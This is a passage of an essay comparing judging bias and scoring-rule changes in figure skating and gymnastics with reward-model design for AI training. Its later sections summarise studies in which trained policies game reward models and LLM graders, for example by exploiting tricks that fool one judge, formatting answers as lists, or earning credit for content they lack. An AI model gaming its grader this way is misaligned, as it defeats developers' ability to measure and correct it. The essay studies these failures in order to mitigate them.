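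The draw also added luck to the results. Zitzewitz cites the pairs event at the 2006 world championships, where the silver and bronze medallists would have swapped places if every judge's scores had counted. The draw dropped honest and dishonest judges equally often, so it didn't reduce a biased judge's average share of the score.

### Did hiding the marks reduce bias?

Keeping judges' marks anonymous could in theory reduce bias or increase it. Anonymity makes votes harder to trade, because a judge can secretly break a promise to vote a certain way. But it also prevents journalists and researchers from identifying a biased judge.

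To find out which effect was stronger, Zitzewitz compared three sets of results.

| Seasons | Scoring | Events | Performances |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 to 2002 | 6.0 system, named marks | 16 | 2,976 |
| 2002 to 2004 | 6.0 system, anonymous marks | 23 | 3,678 |
| 2003 to 2009 | Points system, anonymous marks | 107 | 15,159 |

The anonymous scoresheets ruled out comparing one judge's marks with another's. Zitzewitz therefore measured the compatriot effect, which requires only the panel's combined score and the judges' nationalities:

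score = skater's usual level + usual level of the round + compatriot effect + noise

The compatriot effect counts only when the panel includes a judge from the skater's country.

For the two marks of the 6.0 system combined, the effect was 0.053 points before the scandal and 0.064 under anonymity, a rise of about 20 per cent. It should have fallen slightly, because the average panel had grown from 8.4 to 11.1 judges, so each judge counted for less. Relative to the usual gaps between skaters, the effect was almost the same under the points system as under the anonymous 6.0 system, even though the points system gave judges' opinions less weight.

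The rise was far from statistically significant. The two estimates have standard errors of 0.043 and 0.035, so the true effect could easily have halved or doubled. The results give no evidence that anonymity reduced bias, but they don't establish that it made bias worse. Anonymity also began at the same time as random selection and larger panels, so the comparison can't separate the effects of the three changes.

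Some evidence suggests that vote trading continued. Under the points system, a compatriot on a skater's own panel raised the judges' marks by 0.390 points, and a compatriot judging a different discipline at the same event raised them by 0.094. National taste can't easily explain the second figure, because that judge didn't mark the skater.

Heiniger and Mercier note that the ISU reversed its policy after disputed judging at the 2014 Olympics. Its congress voted in June 2016 to end judges' anonymity, and scoresheets have since shown which judge gave each mark. No study appears to have repeated Zitzewitz's comparison for the years after the change. The figures from BuzzFeed News and Sportico compare judges within a panel, so there are no equivalent figures from the anonymous years.

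Basketball provides some evidence that publicising bias reduces it. Researchers found that referees in the NBA, the American professional league, were biased against players of a different race. The bias later disappeared, most probably because the study had drawn attention to it, according to Heiniger and Mercier.

### Who chooses the judges?

Zitzewitz found, in data from before the 2002 reforms, that national skating federations tended to choose judges who had shown the most national bias in the past. In ski jumping, a central body chose the judges and tended to pick those who had shown the least. This gave ski jumping judges who wanted to go to the Olympics a reason to be fair, and skating judges a reason to favour skaters from their own country.

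The method of selecting judges is a plausible reason why a compatriot judge helps a skater but not a ski jumper, though other differences between the two sports may also contribute.

After 2002, the ISU discussed choosing judges itself but apparently didn't do so. Event organisers still chose which countries would supply judges, and each country's federation still chose the person.

### One biased judge, then two

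Suppose nine judges give a skater 7.50, 7.75, 7.75, 8.00, 8.00, 8.00, 8.25, 8.25 and 8.50 for composition. One of the two judges who gave 7.75 then decides to help the skater and gives 9.50 instead. In the last row of the table, both judges make this change.

| Marks | Plain mean | Trimmed mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 8.00 | 8.00 | 8.00 |
| One judge helps | 8.19 | 8.11 | 8.00 |
| Two judges help | 8.39 | 8.36 | 8.25 |

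With one biased judge, the system drops the 9.50, but the score still rises because the honest 8.50, previously dropped as the highest mark, now counts and the 7.75 is gone. Giving 10.00 instead of 9.50 would not raise the score further, so trimming limits how much one judge can add.

With two biased judges, the system drops one 9.50 and counts the other, so the trimmed mean is almost as high as the plain mean. If biased judges inflated all three components this way in a free dance, where the ISU doubles each component mark, one judge would add 0.64 points and two would add 2.14.

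Dropping the two highest and two lowest marks, as diving does, would protect better against a pair of biased judges. It would also discard more of the honest marks, including the mark of a judge who noticed a mistake the others missed.

### The 2026 ice dance final

Laurence Fournier Beaudry and Guillaume Cizeron of France beat Madison Chock and Evan Bates of the United States by 1.43 points to win the 2026 Olympic ice dance title. They led by 0.46 after the rhythm dance and won the free dance by 0.97.

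Attention soon turned to the French judge, Jezabel Dabouis. Vurley (2026) reported in *Winter Olympics 'rigged' scandal breaks out* that her marks came to 137.45 points for the French couple and 129.74 for the Americans in the free dance, and to 93.34 and 87.6 in the rhythm dance.

The ISU said that a range of scores was normal and that it had several ways to reduce the effect of such differences. It expressed "full confidence in the scores given", according to AP.

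The ISU scoresheet for the free dance lists every judge's marks, so a reader can calculate the score each couple would have received from each judge alone. The table shows how far each judge put the French couple ahead of the Americans. A minus sign means the judge preferred the Americans.

| Judge | French lead in points |
|---|---|
| 1 (France) | +7.71 |
| 2 | −0.70 |
| 3 | +4.28 |
| 4 | −0.03 |
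| 5 | −4.11 |
| 6 | +1.01 |
| 7 | −1.34 |
| 8 | −3.68 |
| 9 | +3.25 |

According to Olympedia, five judges preferred the Americans and four preferred the French, so the Americans would have won the free dance under the old majority rule. But the four preferred the French by an average of 4.1 points, while the five preferred the Americans by an average of only 2.0. An average reflects the size of each preference, so one judge with a very strong preference can affect the result more than under majority rule.

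Skating trims the marks for each element and component separately, so it doesn't drop a judge's whole score, even when the judge is as far out of line as the French one. She gave the Americans the lowest mark on seven of their nine elements, but at least one other judge gave the same mark each time. The system dropped one of these equal marks and counted the rest. Across both couples' 24 elements and components, she was alone in giving the highest or lowest mark only once, for the Americans' presentation.

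Trimming helped the French couple a little. A plain average of all nine judges would have put them ahead by 0.71 points in the free dance instead of 0.97. Part of the difference came from their twizzles, a series of fast turns on one foot, in which Cizeron made what the Daily Herald called a "glaring" mistake. One judge gave the element 0 and the others gave it between 2 and 4. Dropping the 0 and one of the 4s raised the French score by 0.11 points. The judge who gave 0 may have been too harsh, or may have been the only one to punish the mistake properly.

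The Americans would have won gold without the French judge's score, as AP reported, but only if her marks were removed from both dances. The next table shows the result recalculated from the free dance sheet and the ISU sheet for the rhythm dance, dropping the highest and lowest of the remaining marks each time.

| Marks removed | Overall result |
|---|---|
| None | France by 1.43 |
| French judge, free dance only | France by about 0.4 |
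| French judge, both dances | United States by about 0.5 |
| French judge in both dances, American judge in the free dance | France by about 0.3 |

The last row assumes that judge 5 was the American, based on a Golden Skate forum thread, *2026 Olympics* (2026). According to the same thread, no American judged the rhythm dance. Removing one country's judge and keeping the other's isn't a neutral test, especially when both preferred their own couple.

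Another press claim was wrong. Vurley wrote that the French judge was the only one who scored the Americans below 90 in the rhythm dance. The scoresheet shows that three other judges did too, and one of them gave them about 84.

The technical panel also had a large effect. NBC Olympics reported that the panel lowered the level of the Americans' pattern dance after a review. This reduced the element's base value from 9.45 to 8.70. With the higher level and the same marks from the judges, the Americans would have led after the rhythm dance but still lost overall by 0.68.

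The French judge's marks were therefore large enough to decide the title, but the result was so close that it also depended on several other decisions. The scoresheets can't show whether she favoured her compatriots deliberately or sincerely thought they were much better.

### Scoring the judges

A judge is hard to assess from a single close result, but hundreds of marks can reveal a pattern. Gymnastics has monitored its judges this way since 2006, when work began on its Judge Evaluation Program. Heiniger and Mercier later rebuilt the program's statistics.

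Their method compares each mark with a control score, normally the median of the panel's marks and any marks from reference judges, senior officials and later video reviews. The program then calculates:

marking score = (judge's mark − control score) ÷ usual error for a routine of that quality

The usual error is smaller on excellent routines, so dividing by it makes the same mistake count for more. For example, a mark that is 0.18 points too high gives a marking score of 0.75 if the usual error is 0.24 points, and 2.0 if it is 0.09.

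To rate a judge over a whole competition, the program squares these scores, averages them and takes the square root. A perfect judge gets 0, and one whose errors are always the usual size gets 1. Squaring gives large errors more weight. A judge with marking scores of 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 3 gets a rating of 1.56, compared with a plain average of 1.13.

The gymnastics federation uses the ratings to give feedback and to choose judges for its most important competitions. It had also given extra power to hand-picked reference judges, but Heiniger and Mercier found that these judges were no more accurate than the others and recommended ending the practice. They also tried rating judges by whether they put gymnasts in the right order, but abandoned this because, depending on the formula, it either penalised judges for a momentary lapse or added nothing to the marking score.

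An overall rating of a judge's accuracy can easily miss national bias. Suppose a judge marks 100 routines with errors of the usual size, but also adds a bonus as large as a usual error to the marks of five compatriots. The judge's rating rises only from 1.00 to about 1.02. Finding such a judge requires comparing their marks for compatriots with their marks for everyone else.

Skating is now moving in the same direction. *ISU Congress 2026* (Slater, 2026) reports that the ISU and a company called Maelstrom have developed an evaluation system that analyses three seasons of marks from 84 competitions and more than 500 judges for accuracy, consistency and fairness. From the 2026-27 season, the ISU will use the resulting rankings to help appoint judges for the world championships, and it plans to extend this to other major events.

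In July 2026 the ISU (2026) also appointed a head of officials for figure skating, whose role includes evaluating judges and appointing them to events. If the rankings penalise national bias, skating judges will have the kind of career incentive ski jumping judges already had. Neither announcement explains how the system measures fairness or how much weight the rankings will have relative to a federation's own choice.

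### When judges copy the panel

Comparing judges' scores with those of their colleagues gives judges a reason to avoid standing out. The economist Jungmin Lee called this outlier aversion in a 2008 article. A judge who thinks a performance deserves 8.4 but expects the others to give 9.0 can protect their own rating as a judge by giving 8.7.

If all nine judges do this, the panel's score is about 8.7 and its marks look very consistent. Trimming can't help, because no mark stands out, and the monitoring program rates every judge as excellent. A judge who honestly gave 8.4 would look like the worst on the panel. Judges' expectations of one another's marks probably depend on the skater's reputation, so this kind of monitoring could strengthen reputation bias while reducing open disagreement.

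Judges copy more easily when they can see one another's marks. Heiniger and Mercier cite a gymnastics study in which judges adjusted their marks towards the panel's when they could see the other judges' marks. Keeping marks hidden until every judge has finished prevents direct copying, but judges can still guess what the others will give.

Comparing judges with a control score from outside the panel would reward them for accuracy instead of agreement with each other. In gymnastics, experts sometimes set this score by reviewing video after the competition. Heiniger and Mercier warn that these reviews can also be biased if the experts know who the judges were and what scores they gave. Reviewing every routine would take a lot of work, so a federation might review a random sample without telling the judges which routines it had chosen.

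### Panels of reward models

AI developers can also use a panel, either by training several reward models (an ensemble) or by using several LLM judges. The benefit depends on how the developers combine the scores.

Suppose three reward models each score an honest answer at 6. A second answer, which uses a trick that fools only the first model, scores 10, 5 and 5. Its average is 6.67, so training on the average would favour the trick. Its median and lowest score are both 5, so training on either would favour the honest answer. If the trick fooled all three models, training on the median or lowest score would favour it too.

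Coste, Anwar, Kirk and Krueger tested cautious ways of combining scores in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023). They trained five reward models and treated a larger model's scores as the true ones. One method used the lowest of the five scores, and another lowered the score when the models disagreed. When the system generated many answers and kept the best-scoring one, these methods almost eliminated reward hacking. In reinforcement learning they reduced it, and combining them with a small KL penalty prevented it.

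The true judge supplied the training preferences in that experiment, and in some runs a quarter of them were reversed at random. The five models therefore learned from data with random errors but no shared bias, which is the easiest case for a panel.

*Helping or Herding?*, a second paper from 2023, by Eisenstein and colleagues, was less encouraging. It also found that ensembles worked better than single reward models. The improvement was larger when the models had been pretrained separately, before they saw the preference data, because their mistakes were then less similar. But some reward hacking survived even in those ensembles because all the models shared certain errors. For example, policies learned to write their answers as lists.

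A formula shows why shared errors matter so much. If *n* judges make errors of the same typical size, and the correlation between any two judges' errors is ρ, then:

typical error of the average = typical error of one judge × √(ρ + (1 − ρ) ÷ n)

Averaging nine judges' scores reduces the typical error to a third of one judge's if their errors are uncorrelated, but only to 75 per cent if the errors have a correlation of 0.5. At that correlation, increasing the panel to 100 judges would reduce the error only to 71 per cent.

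Language models share many errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg, Peng and Garg, 2025) examined more than 350 models. On one set of test results, two models that both got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. On a test with four options, two models picking wrong answers at random would match a third of the time. Larger and more accurate models made especially similar errors, even when they came from different developers.

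In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), Goel and colleagues found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, and that LLM judges favour models whose mistakes resemble their own. A developer who picks the three most accurate models as judges may therefore get a less independent panel than they would expect from three different companies' models.

In Yue and Vance's 2026 experiment, a second judge would have caught many of the wrong answers that got past the training judge. More judges wouldn't have helped in the medical experiment by Mahmoud and colleagues the same year, because three strong models favoured the longer, less accurate answers when they had the rubric.

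Choosing one judge at random for each answer, as skating once chose which marks counted, requires fewer judgements than asking the whole panel. But over thousands of answers, the policy receives roughly the average of the judges' scores. A trick that greatly impresses one judge and only slightly annoys the others will still raise that average, as in the example with scores of 10, 5 and 5.

### Checking the raters

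Developers also monitor the people whose preferences train a reward model. For InstructGPT, an early model trained with RLHF, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, chosen partly by how closely their rankings of answers matched its researchers' rankings. According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang and colleagues, 2022), these contractors agreed with one another on about 73 per cent of comparisons.

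Raters may often disagree because some are careless or because the answers are close in quality. When they mostly agree, they may all be accurate or all be making the same mistake.

Raters can also become reluctant to disagree with the majority. Suppose a rater finds an error in a long, confident answer but expects four out of five colleagues to miss it. If the company keeps the raters who agree most with the majority, the rater's safest choice is to prefer the wrong answer. Choices like this train the reward model to predict what raters expect other raters to like.

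Companies can avoid this by mixing in test comparisons where they already know which answer is better. For instance, they could take a correct answer, add one false claim and some polished formatting, and see which version each rater prefers. The tests must look like ordinary work, or raters will take extra care only when they recognise one.

A single accuracy figure for each rater isn't enough because it can hide a bias, just as a gymnastics judge's overall rating can hide national bias. If a rater gets 95 ordinary comparisons right but gets all five that involve a flattering answer wrong, the rater still scores 95 per cent, and the five mistakes all push the policy in the same direction. Reporting accuracy separately for long, confident and flattering answers would expose the problem in both human raters and LLM judges.

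Human raters may also be less independent than they appear. *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, a small 2023 study by Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West, estimated that 33 to 46 per cent of crowd workers used a language model to complete a summarising task. If raters do the same when they compare answers, a company could pay nine people for judgements that mostly come from one model.

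## What happens after the scoring rules are rewritten?

Sports federations revise their codes regularly, partly to stop tactics that score higher than they should. Since 2006, skating and gymnastics have tried caps, lower point values, vaguer criteria, bans and appeals. A change has usually ended the tactic that prompted it, and athletes have then put their effort into whatever scored best under the new rules. AI developers have started changing their rubrics for the same reason, and so far this has slowed reward hacking but not ended it.

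### Skating's 2018 package

After the 2018 Olympics, where Alina Zagitova won gold with every free-skate jump in the second half, the ISU changed several rules at once. Hersh reported the main ones for singles skaters:

- The 10 per cent bonus would apply only to the last jumping pass of the short programme and the last three of the free skate.
- Skaters could repeat only one kind of quadruple jump in a free skate, instead of two.
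- Two kinds of quad lost nearly 8 per cent of their base value, and three lost more than 10 per cent.
- GOE would run from −5 to +5 instead of −3 to +3, and a fall would normally cost five steps.

The top ten men and women in the Olympic free skates had all done at least four jumping passes in the bonus period, so the new limit affected all of them. For a program with seven jumps worth 6.0 points each, the limit cut the maximum bonus from 4.2 points to 1.8. A fourth late jump would tire the skater without adding to the bonus.

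After the cap, skaters had to decide which jumps to save for their last three passes, rather than how many to save for the end. Putting a 10-point combination there instead of a 5-point jump gains half a point.

The ISU also published the new values late, ten days before its congress, when some coaches had already choreographed the next season's programmes. Tom Zakrajsek, who coached Vincent Zhou, supported the limit but told Hersh that many top choreographers had expected four bonus jumps in the free skate. Skaters had to rework their programmes, and parents had to pay for the related travel.

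### A fall stops paying

Before these changes, a quad with a fall could outscore a good triple. The table shows the points for a fully rotated quad with a fall under the old and new values, assuming the lowest mark from every judge and including the one-point deduction for the fall.

| Jump | Quad with a fall, old rules | Quad with a fall, new rules | Triple with a GOE of 0, new rules |
|---|---|---|---|
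| Toe loop | 5.3 | 3.75 | 4.2 |
| Salchow | 5.5 | 3.85 | 4.3 |
| Loop | 7.0 | 4.25 | 4.9 |
| Flip | 7.3 | 4.5 | 5.3 |
| Lutz | 8.6 | 4.75 | 5.9 |

Under the new rules, even an ordinary triple scored more than a fall on the corresponding quad. About half of the drop in the fallen quad's score came from lower base values. The rest came from making the grade of execution (GOE) a percentage of base value, so the penalty grew with the difficulty of the jump.

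Quads were still worth attempting for skaters who could land them fairly often. Assuming a landed quad gets +2 and the triple it replaces gets +3, a skater had to land about 22 per cent of quadruple toe loops to break even under the new rules, up from about 7 per cent. For the quadruple Lutz, the figure rose from zero to about 32 per cent.

These figures, and so part of the new deterrent's strength, depend on judges giving −5 for a fall. Alexander Lakernik, then an ISU vice-president, told Hersh that judges should start from the +1 or +2 that a good jump deserved and subtract five, which gives −4 or −3. At −3, a quadruple Lutz with a fall would earn 7.05 points after the deduction, almost as much as a triple Lutz with +2. Ted Barton said judges had worked that way in the scoring system's early years but had since come to give nearly every fall the lowest mark.

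### The best jumpers kept adding quads

The wider GOE scale also raised the reward for an excellent quad. A quadruple Lutz with top marks from every judge had been worth 16.6 points, with 13.6 in base value and 3.0 in GOE. After the change, its base value was 11.5, but GOE could add half of that, for a total of 17.25. A perfect triple Lutz rose from 8.1 to 8.85, so the gap between the two jumps fell only from 8.5 points to 8.4.

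The new scoring rules made a bad quadruple jump worth much less but barely reduced the advantage of a perfect one, so skaters who could land quads well had about as much reason to do them as before.

The limit on repeats worked in a similar way. It cut the number of quads that a skater with four kinds could do in a free skate from six to five. Nathan Chen did six at the 2018 Olympics and five when he won the 2022 title. Zhou welcomed the limit because it would help balance the programme.

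But a skater could get around the limit on repeated quads by learning more kinds of quad. Ilia Malinin of the United States learned all six, including the quadruple Axel, which has an extra half turn. At the Grand Prix Final in December 2025, he landed a quad in each of the seven jumping passes of his free skate, the most the repeat rule allowed.

Quads also spread to the women's event. No woman attempted one at the 2018 Olympics, but Alexandra Trusova of Russia landed five in her free skate in 2022 and won silver. The new rules didn't prevent this, but they probably didn't cause it either, since Trusova had already landed quads as a junior before they took effect.

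These are the most successful cases, so they can't show what happened to falls or quads across the whole field. A proper comparison would count the same skaters' attempts and falls in the seasons just before and after the change.

### The rules for 2026-27

The ISU has now limited jumps more directly. According to Slater, from the 2026-27 season the free skate can include at most six jump elements, so Malinin's seven-quad layout no longer fits. Skaters can do any one type of jump at most three times, subject to the existing limits on repeats.

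One of the required spins is now a choreographic spin, which needs only three revolutions, on one or both feet, with any number of changes of foot. The technical committee said it wanted to give skaters more creative freedom. Without a list of features to collect, skaters have less reason to contort themselves into awkward-looking positions that score well. But they have more reason to please the judges, whose marks for quality are the part of the score most influenced by reputation and national bias.

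By contrast, the federation has become stricter about mistakes. Slater, in *ISU tightens GOE rules and refines judging criteria*, explains that a fall, a step-out, a landing on two feet or a wrong take-off edge now caps the grade of execution (GOE). Judges previously had more freedom to let good height or speed offset the fault. Step sequences and spins also need clearer variety and control to earn a higher level.

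A ceiling is harder to game than a deduction because a skater can't make up for the fault with something else. But it works only if the officials notice the fault. A skater who has trouble with a take-off edge now gains more from both correcting the fault and hiding it.

### Gymnastics without a perfect 10

Until 2006, a gymnastics score could not exceed 10. Judges made deductions from a starting value based on the routine's difficulty, and once that value reached 10, harder skills earned nothing more. The International Gymnastics Federation (FIG) then introduced the present system, in which the difficulty score has no upper limit.

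The code shows how far difficulty has grown. In 2006 the hardest moves in the women's table were worth 0.7 points. By 2019 the federation had extended the scale to 1.0 for a floor move with two somersaults and three twists by the American gymnast Simone Biles.

The federation has tried to restrain this growth. It raised the penalty for a fall from 0.5 points to 0.8 in 2006 and to 1.0 in 2009. It also reduced the number of skills that count from ten to eight, for women in 2009 and for men in 2025.

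Suppose a routine has eight skills worth 0.5 and two worth 0.3. They add up to 4.6 points if all ten count, but only 4.0 if just the best eight do. The gymnast can leave out the two easy skills and have two fewer chances to make a mistake. But apart from points for connecting skills, the only way to recover the lost 0.6 is to make the remaining eight harder. The cap discourages gymnasts from adding easy skills and makes the difficulty of each skill matter more.

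FIG has also cut the values of particular moves. The Amanar, a women's vault with two and a half twists, was worth 6.5 points in the 2009 to 2012 code and 5.4 in the 2022 to 2024 code. Other vaults lost value too, but the Amanar's lead over the version with two twists also shrank, from 0.7 points to 0.4. Gymnasts could still gain from the extra half twist, but they had less reason to risk it if they were unsure of the landing.

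### Low values for Biles's moves

In 2019 the International Gymnastics Federation (FIG) gave Simone Biles's new beam dismount, a double somersault with two twists, a value of 0.8. Biles and USA Gymnastics thought this was too low. FIG replied that it considered risk and safety as well as difficulty, and warned that gymnasts attempting such dismounts could land on their necks.

The reasoning was that a high value would tempt gymnasts to try the move when they could not do it safely. Biles could, but the table has to give a move the same value for every gymnast, so a value that reflected the difficulty for her might have put others in danger.

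Biles performed the dismount in qualifying at the 2019 world championships, which was enough to have it named after her, but she used an easier one in the beam final. The low value seems to have discouraged even her from repeating it.

It had less effect on Biles's Yurchenko double pike, a vault with two somersaults in a piked position, which no other woman had landed in competition. In 2021 the federation gave it a provisional value of 6.6, again less than her supporters had expected, and the next code lowered it to 6.4. Biles kept doing the vault, and at the 2023 world championships she accepted a half-point penalty so that her coach could stand beside the landing mat to help if needed. After the penalty, the vault was still worth 5.9 points of difficulty, more than the 5.6 for her other main vault.

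A low value therefore discourages a move only if the athlete has an alternative that scores nearly as well. It also misleads any spectators who take the number as a measure of how hard the move is. A federation that worries about safety could publish two numbers, one for difficulty and a lower one for points, but this would make the deliberate discount obvious and perhaps harder to defend.

### Bans and their price

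A ban is the simplest way to deal with a dangerous move. Gymnasts are no longer allowed to perform roll-out skills on floor, which are somersaults that end with the gymnast landing on the upper back and rolling. Elena Mukhina, a Soviet world champion, broke her neck practising one in 1980. Gymnasts have little reason to train a skill that earns no credit, and they can put the time into other hard skills.

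Figure skating banned the backflip in the 1970s, but the penalty was only two points. At the 2024 European championships, Adam Siao Him Fa of France did one anyway, accepted the deduction and won easily. A skater with a large lead could break the ban to entertain the crowd and still win. The ISU lifted the ban later that year.

### Who may appeal a score?

A federation can also correct individual scores. In gymnastics, a coach may file an inquiry about a gymnast's difficulty score, but not the execution score. A federation can't question the score of another country's gymnast. Coaches normally have to file before the next gymnast's score appears, and the coach of the last gymnast has one minute.

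That minute decided the bronze medal in the women's floor final at the 2024 Olympics. According to the Swiss Federal Supreme Court's *Awarding of the bronze medal in the women's artistic gymnastics floor exercise* (2026), Jordan Chiles of the United States competed last and scored 13.666, behind Ana Maria Barbosu of Romania, who had scored 13.700. Chiles's coach made an inquiry, and the senior jury raised Chiles's score to 13.766, which put her third.

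The Romanians appealed to the Court of Arbitration for Sport (CAS). Its panel found that the coach had spoken one minute and four seconds after the score appeared. It restored the original 13.666 and awarded the bronze to Barbosu. Chiles later produced new video and audio of the final. In January 2026 the Swiss court ruled that this recording might show the inquiry was made in time, and sent the case back to CAS.

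According to Sportlegis' *The Jordan Chiles CAS Award from the Paris Olympics* (2026), courts normally refuse to review "field of play" decisions such as scores and penalties. The Swiss court made an exception for the deadline because FIG had no proper system for enforcing it, a failure the court called gross negligence. The court would not review another Romanian gymnast's 0.1-point penalty for stepping out of bounds. Without that penalty, the gymnast, Sabrina Maneca-Voinea, would have scored 13.800 and finished ahead of Barbosu and Chiles.

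The case, which concerns when the coach spoke rather than whether Chiles deserved the extra tenth, remains open. In November 2026 Reuters' *Gymnastics-Olympic medallist Barbosu suspended for two years for whereabouts failures* (2026), mainly about a separate anti-doping case, reported that the parties had asked that no hearing take place before May 2027. By then the dispute will have lasted almost three years.

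### Should skaters be able to challenge a call?

Figure skating allows protests only against arithmetic errors. Broken Ice's *The Push for Real Time Score Inquiries in Figure Skating* quotes the rule, which excludes protests over a misidentified element or level. Carol Lane, an ice dance coach, described a spin that received level three after earning level four all season. A technical controller who later reviewed the video with her agreed that the panel had made a mistake, but nobody could change the result.

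Lane suggests one challenge per programme. An independent panel away from the rink would see only the disputed element, which might reduce the influence of the skater's reputation and the rest of the performance. Jackie Wong, founder of the website Rocker Skating, supports better reviews but told Broken Ice that skaters might game the system with frivolous requests.

The ISU has not decided whether to let skaters challenge judges' scores. Kellar's *ISU Leaders Discuss Rule Changes for this Year, Future* (2026) reported that the ISU's new technical leaders first spoke to journalists on 16 October. The next day, Lenta.ru's *ISU рассмотрит возможность разрешить фигуристам оспаривать оценки судей* (2026) quoted Leena Laaksonen, who chairs the singles and pairs committee, as saying that the committee had discussed challenges but needed wider consultation and a clear procedure.

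Appeals also bias the scores. Suppose officials make 20 mistakes at an event, ten in the skaters' favour and ten against them. If coaches challenge only the ten that hurt their skaters and win every time, the ten remaining mistakes all favour the skaters. The scores contain fewer errors, but their average is too high. Skaters whose coaches know the rules best also gain an advantage. Allowing rivals to challenge generous calls would correct more errors but lead to more disputes.

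### From codes to rubrics

The five tools have rough counterparts in AI training.

| Tool | What it discouraged in sport | Where the effort went | AI counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap | Seven late jumps, repeated quads | The last three passes, new kinds of quad | Bounded reward |
| Lower value | Falling on quads, Biles's dismount | Clean quads, other hard moves | Changing a criterion's weight |
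| Vaguer criteria | Awkward spin positions | Pleasing the judges | Hiding criteria, broader grading |
| Ban | Roll-outs | Other hard skills | A criterion that removes credit |
| Appeal | Wrong difficulty scores | Deadlines, challenging only low scores | Critique and debate |

Unlike a federation, a reward designer can change the rules at every training step, and can discard a policy that has learned a bad habit and return to an earlier version.

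### Hiding part of the rubric

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, removed a random part of each rubric at every training step. All the answers to one question at that step are still graded on the same criteria, so that the comparison is fair. At the next step, the selection changes:

reward = weight of the kept criteria that the answer meets ÷ weight of all kept criteria

The researchers trained Qwen3 models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on medical and science questions, with GPT-4o-mini as the grader. Every 20 steps, a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, used the full rubrics to grade answers to a separate set of questions. Sonnet was too expensive to use throughout training because it cost 20 times as much as GPT-4o-mini.

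Without dropout, the strong grader's medical score for the largest model peaked at 31.2 per cent around step 240 and then fell, while the weak grader's score kept rising to 72 per cent. The table shows the strong grader's scores for this model with and without about half of the criteria hidden.

| Test | Hidden criteria | Best score | Average, steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | None | 31.2 | 28.2 |
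| Medicine | About half | 31.5 | 30.1 |
| Science | None | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| Science | About half | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout helped mostly late in training. In science, the score still fell 16.4 points from its peak with dropout, compared with 21.5 points without it. A developer who could recognise the peak and stop there would gain little from dropout in medicine and about two points in science. Dropout is useful when the developer can't get enough strong grading to find the peak, and it requires no extra grading.

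A trick still earns a reward on average under this method. Suppose two answers each lead their groups by four points, one because of a single four-point criterion and the other because of four one-point criteria. With half the criteria hidden, each keeps a two-point lead on average. But the first answer's lead is either four points or nothing, while the second's is between one and three points in seven cases out of eight. A trick that satisfies one criterion therefore gives a noisier signal than broad improvement, and the policy should learn it more slowly. Yang and colleagues offer this as an intuition and haven't established that it explains their results.

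In a series of medical runs, hiding 20 to 50 per cent of the criteria did at least as well as hiding none, but hiding 60 per cent did slightly worse. Another method, which gave more weight to the criteria that best separated the policy's answers, scored 27.0 in the late period, below the 28.2 without any remedy. Those criteria may be the ones the policy is learning to exploit.

Rubrics often contain near-duplicates, such as "well organised" and "clearly structured". If the system hides each criterion independently with probability one half, both disappear only a quarter of the time. Hiding similar criteria as a block raises this to half. Block hiding further improved the strong grader's scores for every model size in both subjects.

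### Attacking the rubric before training

A developer can also look for loopholes before the model being trained finds them. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this automatically. One AI agent writes a bad answer that meets every criterion in the rubric, and a separate judge checks that the answer is actually bad. Another agent then revises the rubric so that the bad answer loses points, and the cycle repeats for up to seven rounds.

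For example, a rubric for a question about the capital of France might check only whether the answer names Paris. An answer that names Paris but places it in Asia would get full marks. The repaired rubric would also check the location.

The researchers tested the repaired rubrics on pairs of answers where one was known to be better. The rubrics picked the better answer 77.1 per cent of the time, compared with 70.1 per cent for rubrics that an AI model wrote in one attempt and 74.0 per cent for the best rival method. The number of criteria hardly grew, so the improvement didn't come from adding more of them.

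This worked well only when the attacker wrote a real answer. When it only described possible loopholes, accuracy was 71.7 per cent, and some repairs seem to have penalised good answers. A federation could try something similar by paying coaches to design the ugliest programme that would win under a draft code.

Policies trained with the repaired rubrics got the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons. They also kept their lead when the benchmarks adjusted for length and formatting, which suggests they weren't winning through padding. But the researchers call this indirect evidence about reward hacking. A direct test would track true quality through a long training run, as the dropout experiment did, to see whether it eventually fell.

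### Revising the rubric during training

Athletes find new loopholes after a new scoring code comes into force, and a policy trained against a rubric can do the same when the rubric is revised. *MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) alternates between training the policy and revising the rubric that scores it.

They began with a grading fault they call vacuous credit, which is credit for something the answer doesn't contain. In one case, a patient asked how often to have check-ups after a heart procedure and whether this varied by region. The rubric required the model to ask where the patient lived. The model only mentioned that guidelines differ between regions, but the grader gave it credit.

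To measure the fault, researchers deleted from 1,000 answers the text that had satisfied a particular criterion. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82 per cent of cases, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini in 70 per cent.

MetaRubric responds by capping the credit. The grader gives three scores between 0 and 1, for whether the answer satisfies the criterion, whether it contains the required content, and whether evidence supports it. The lowest score counts:

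credit = min(satisfaction, content, support)

If the scores are 0.9, 0.1 and 0.8, the answer gets the lowest, 0.1, rather than the average, 0.6. A strength can't cancel a serious fault, just as it can't under skating's new limits on GOE.

Between stages of training, the system also clarifies criteria that the policy's responses have shown to be ambiguous. It might change "considers the patient's location" to "asks for the patient's location". It accepts a change only if the change brings grading closer to the judgments of a reference panel and a separate check finds that the requirement still means the same. Without these safeguards, the rubric could drift towards whatever the policy already does. The system gives more weight to groups of criteria that the policy often fails, within limits that keep minor requirements from outweighing essential ones.

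On PubMedQA, a test of medical research questions with known answers, three small models scored 6.0, 6.8 and 20.4 points higher when trained with MetaRubric than with ordinary GRPO. Much of that gain did not require MetaRubric, since three other training algorithms also beat ordinary GRPO, and the best of them came within 0.2 to 1.8 points of MetaRubric.

Revision seems to have mattered more than the cap. One model scored 13.0 on a harder health test. Removing the evidence checks lowered that score by 1.2 points, and freezing the wording and weights lowered it by 3.2. When Fan and Yoon trained a fresh model on the finished rubric, it scored 9.0, below the 10.6 from ordinary GRPO. A rubric revised to correct mistakes a model makes late in training may work poorly at the start. But they ran each setting only once, so some of these differences could be chance.

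### Limiting the total reward

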